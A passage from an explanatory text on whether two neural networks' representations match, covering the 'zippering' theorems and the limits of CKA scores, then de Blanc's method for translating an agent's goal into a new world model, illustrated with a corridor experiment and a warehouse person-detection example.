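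The second theorem starts from an affine match at the final layer alone and works backwards, which Yamins and Nayebi call zippering. If two networks agree at one layer, the neurons of the layer before must match too, and so on towards the input. Roeder and colleagues' result could supply the starting match when the outputs are equal. Zippering needs several assumptions:

- Both networks solve the same task, and the comparison covers only inputs from that task.
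- Both are minimal, meaning roughly that no layer contains redundant neurons.
- Their weights do not belong to a small exceptional set in which different early layers can produce the same later ones. Weights drawn at random would almost never belong to it, but training does not draw weights at random.
- If the final layers match only approximately, the mismatch must be small, because it can grow at each step back. Yamins and Nayebi do not calculate the constants that determine how fast it grows.

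The theory measures a task's difficulty at a given layer by the smallest number of neurons whose kinks a successful network must use there. In its version for Transformers, individual neurons match inside each block, but the activations passed between blocks match only up to an affine map.

The warehouse networks could satisfy all these assumptions and still give different outputs for the person in the dark coat, because if everyone in the task's photographs wears a vest, recognising shapes works no better than recognising vests. Adding varied clothing would make the task harder and rule out the network that relies on vests. Retraining on different photographs also changes the task, so the first assumption may not hold.

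Yamins and Nayebi apply the same reasoning to CKA. A score from a finite set of inputs supports conclusions about only those inputs, unless agreement on them would force agreement on every input in the task. For photographs, a set that could force such agreement would have to be enormous. In a region of image space where no ReLU neuron switches on or off, a layer's activations are an affine function of the pixels. For greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels, determining that function takes 10,001 suitably varied images, and a deep network has a vast number of regions.

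The alternative is to define CKA over the task's whole input distribution. A score of exactly 1 then implies the two layers match, up to rotation and scale, on almost every input. If the distribution also covers the task's whole domain, the match holds for every input in that domain, because activations change continuously with the input. However, an operator can only estimate this score from a sample, and a distribution without dark coats does not cover that part of the domain.

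For scores slightly below 1, Yamins and Nayebi bound the mismatch that remains after the best rotation and rescaling. As a share of the new layer's variance, it is at most

√(2r(1 − CKA) / PR)

where PR is that layer's participation ratio and r is at most the number of neurons in the two layers together. For two layers of 512 neurons with a PR of 10, this guarantees nothing at a CKA of 0.95. Limiting the mismatch to 10% of the variance takes a score of about 0.99995.

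A low score doesn't prove a difference either. Yamins and Nayebi describe two networks that compute the same function from the same two features. One network has many copies of the neuron for the first feature, and the other has many copies of the neuron for the second. With ten copies each, CKA is only 0.20, although an affine map relates the layers exactly. Yamins and Nayebi therefore propose removing the duplicates before computing the score.

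### Carrying a goal into a new model of the world

The theorems concern whether two representations match. When they do not, a system with a goal must also decide what the goal now requires. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature. This goal is defined in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces its model with a quantum one in which atoms are not basic objects, the goal may no longer be well defined.

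De Blanc's proposal is to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one. For a new state s, let φ(t | s) be the probability that it corresponds to the old state t. If U(t) is the value that the goal gives to t, then the value of s is

Σₜ φ(t | s) U(t)

The method chooses φ without using the names of the states. It also uses a second map, from the old model to the new one. It adjusts both maps until each model can predict as accurately as possible how the other's hidden states change after each action and the agent's sensor readings in each state.

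In de Blanc's test, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and sense whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five locations. A search from random starting points found several locally optimal maps. The best map from ten runs matched the new right-hand end to the old one with near certainty, so the goal carried over as one would expect.

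The new middle location had no clear counterpart. The map assigned it to the old second location with a probability of 0.503 and to the old third with 0.496. This did not affect a goal about the end of the corridor. But if the goal had been to stand at the second location, the middle one would have been worth about half as much as the new second location, and neither model shows whether the designer would have wanted that.

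The method also depends on a link to the world outside the models. De Blanc assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, and these anchor the map much as shared photographs anchor a similarity score. If two states lead to the same sensor readings after every sequence of actions, the structure of the models gives no reason to treat them differently. De Blanc leaves open what to do when the sensors change, as they would if the warehouse installed new cameras.

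The warehouse example has a case like the middle of the corridor. Suppose the old network distinguished only people, vehicles and empty aisles, and the new one also recognises a driver sitting inside a forklift. A map based on structure might treat the new category as half "person" and half "vehicle". The operator would have to consider the rule's purpose to decide whether it closes the aisle.
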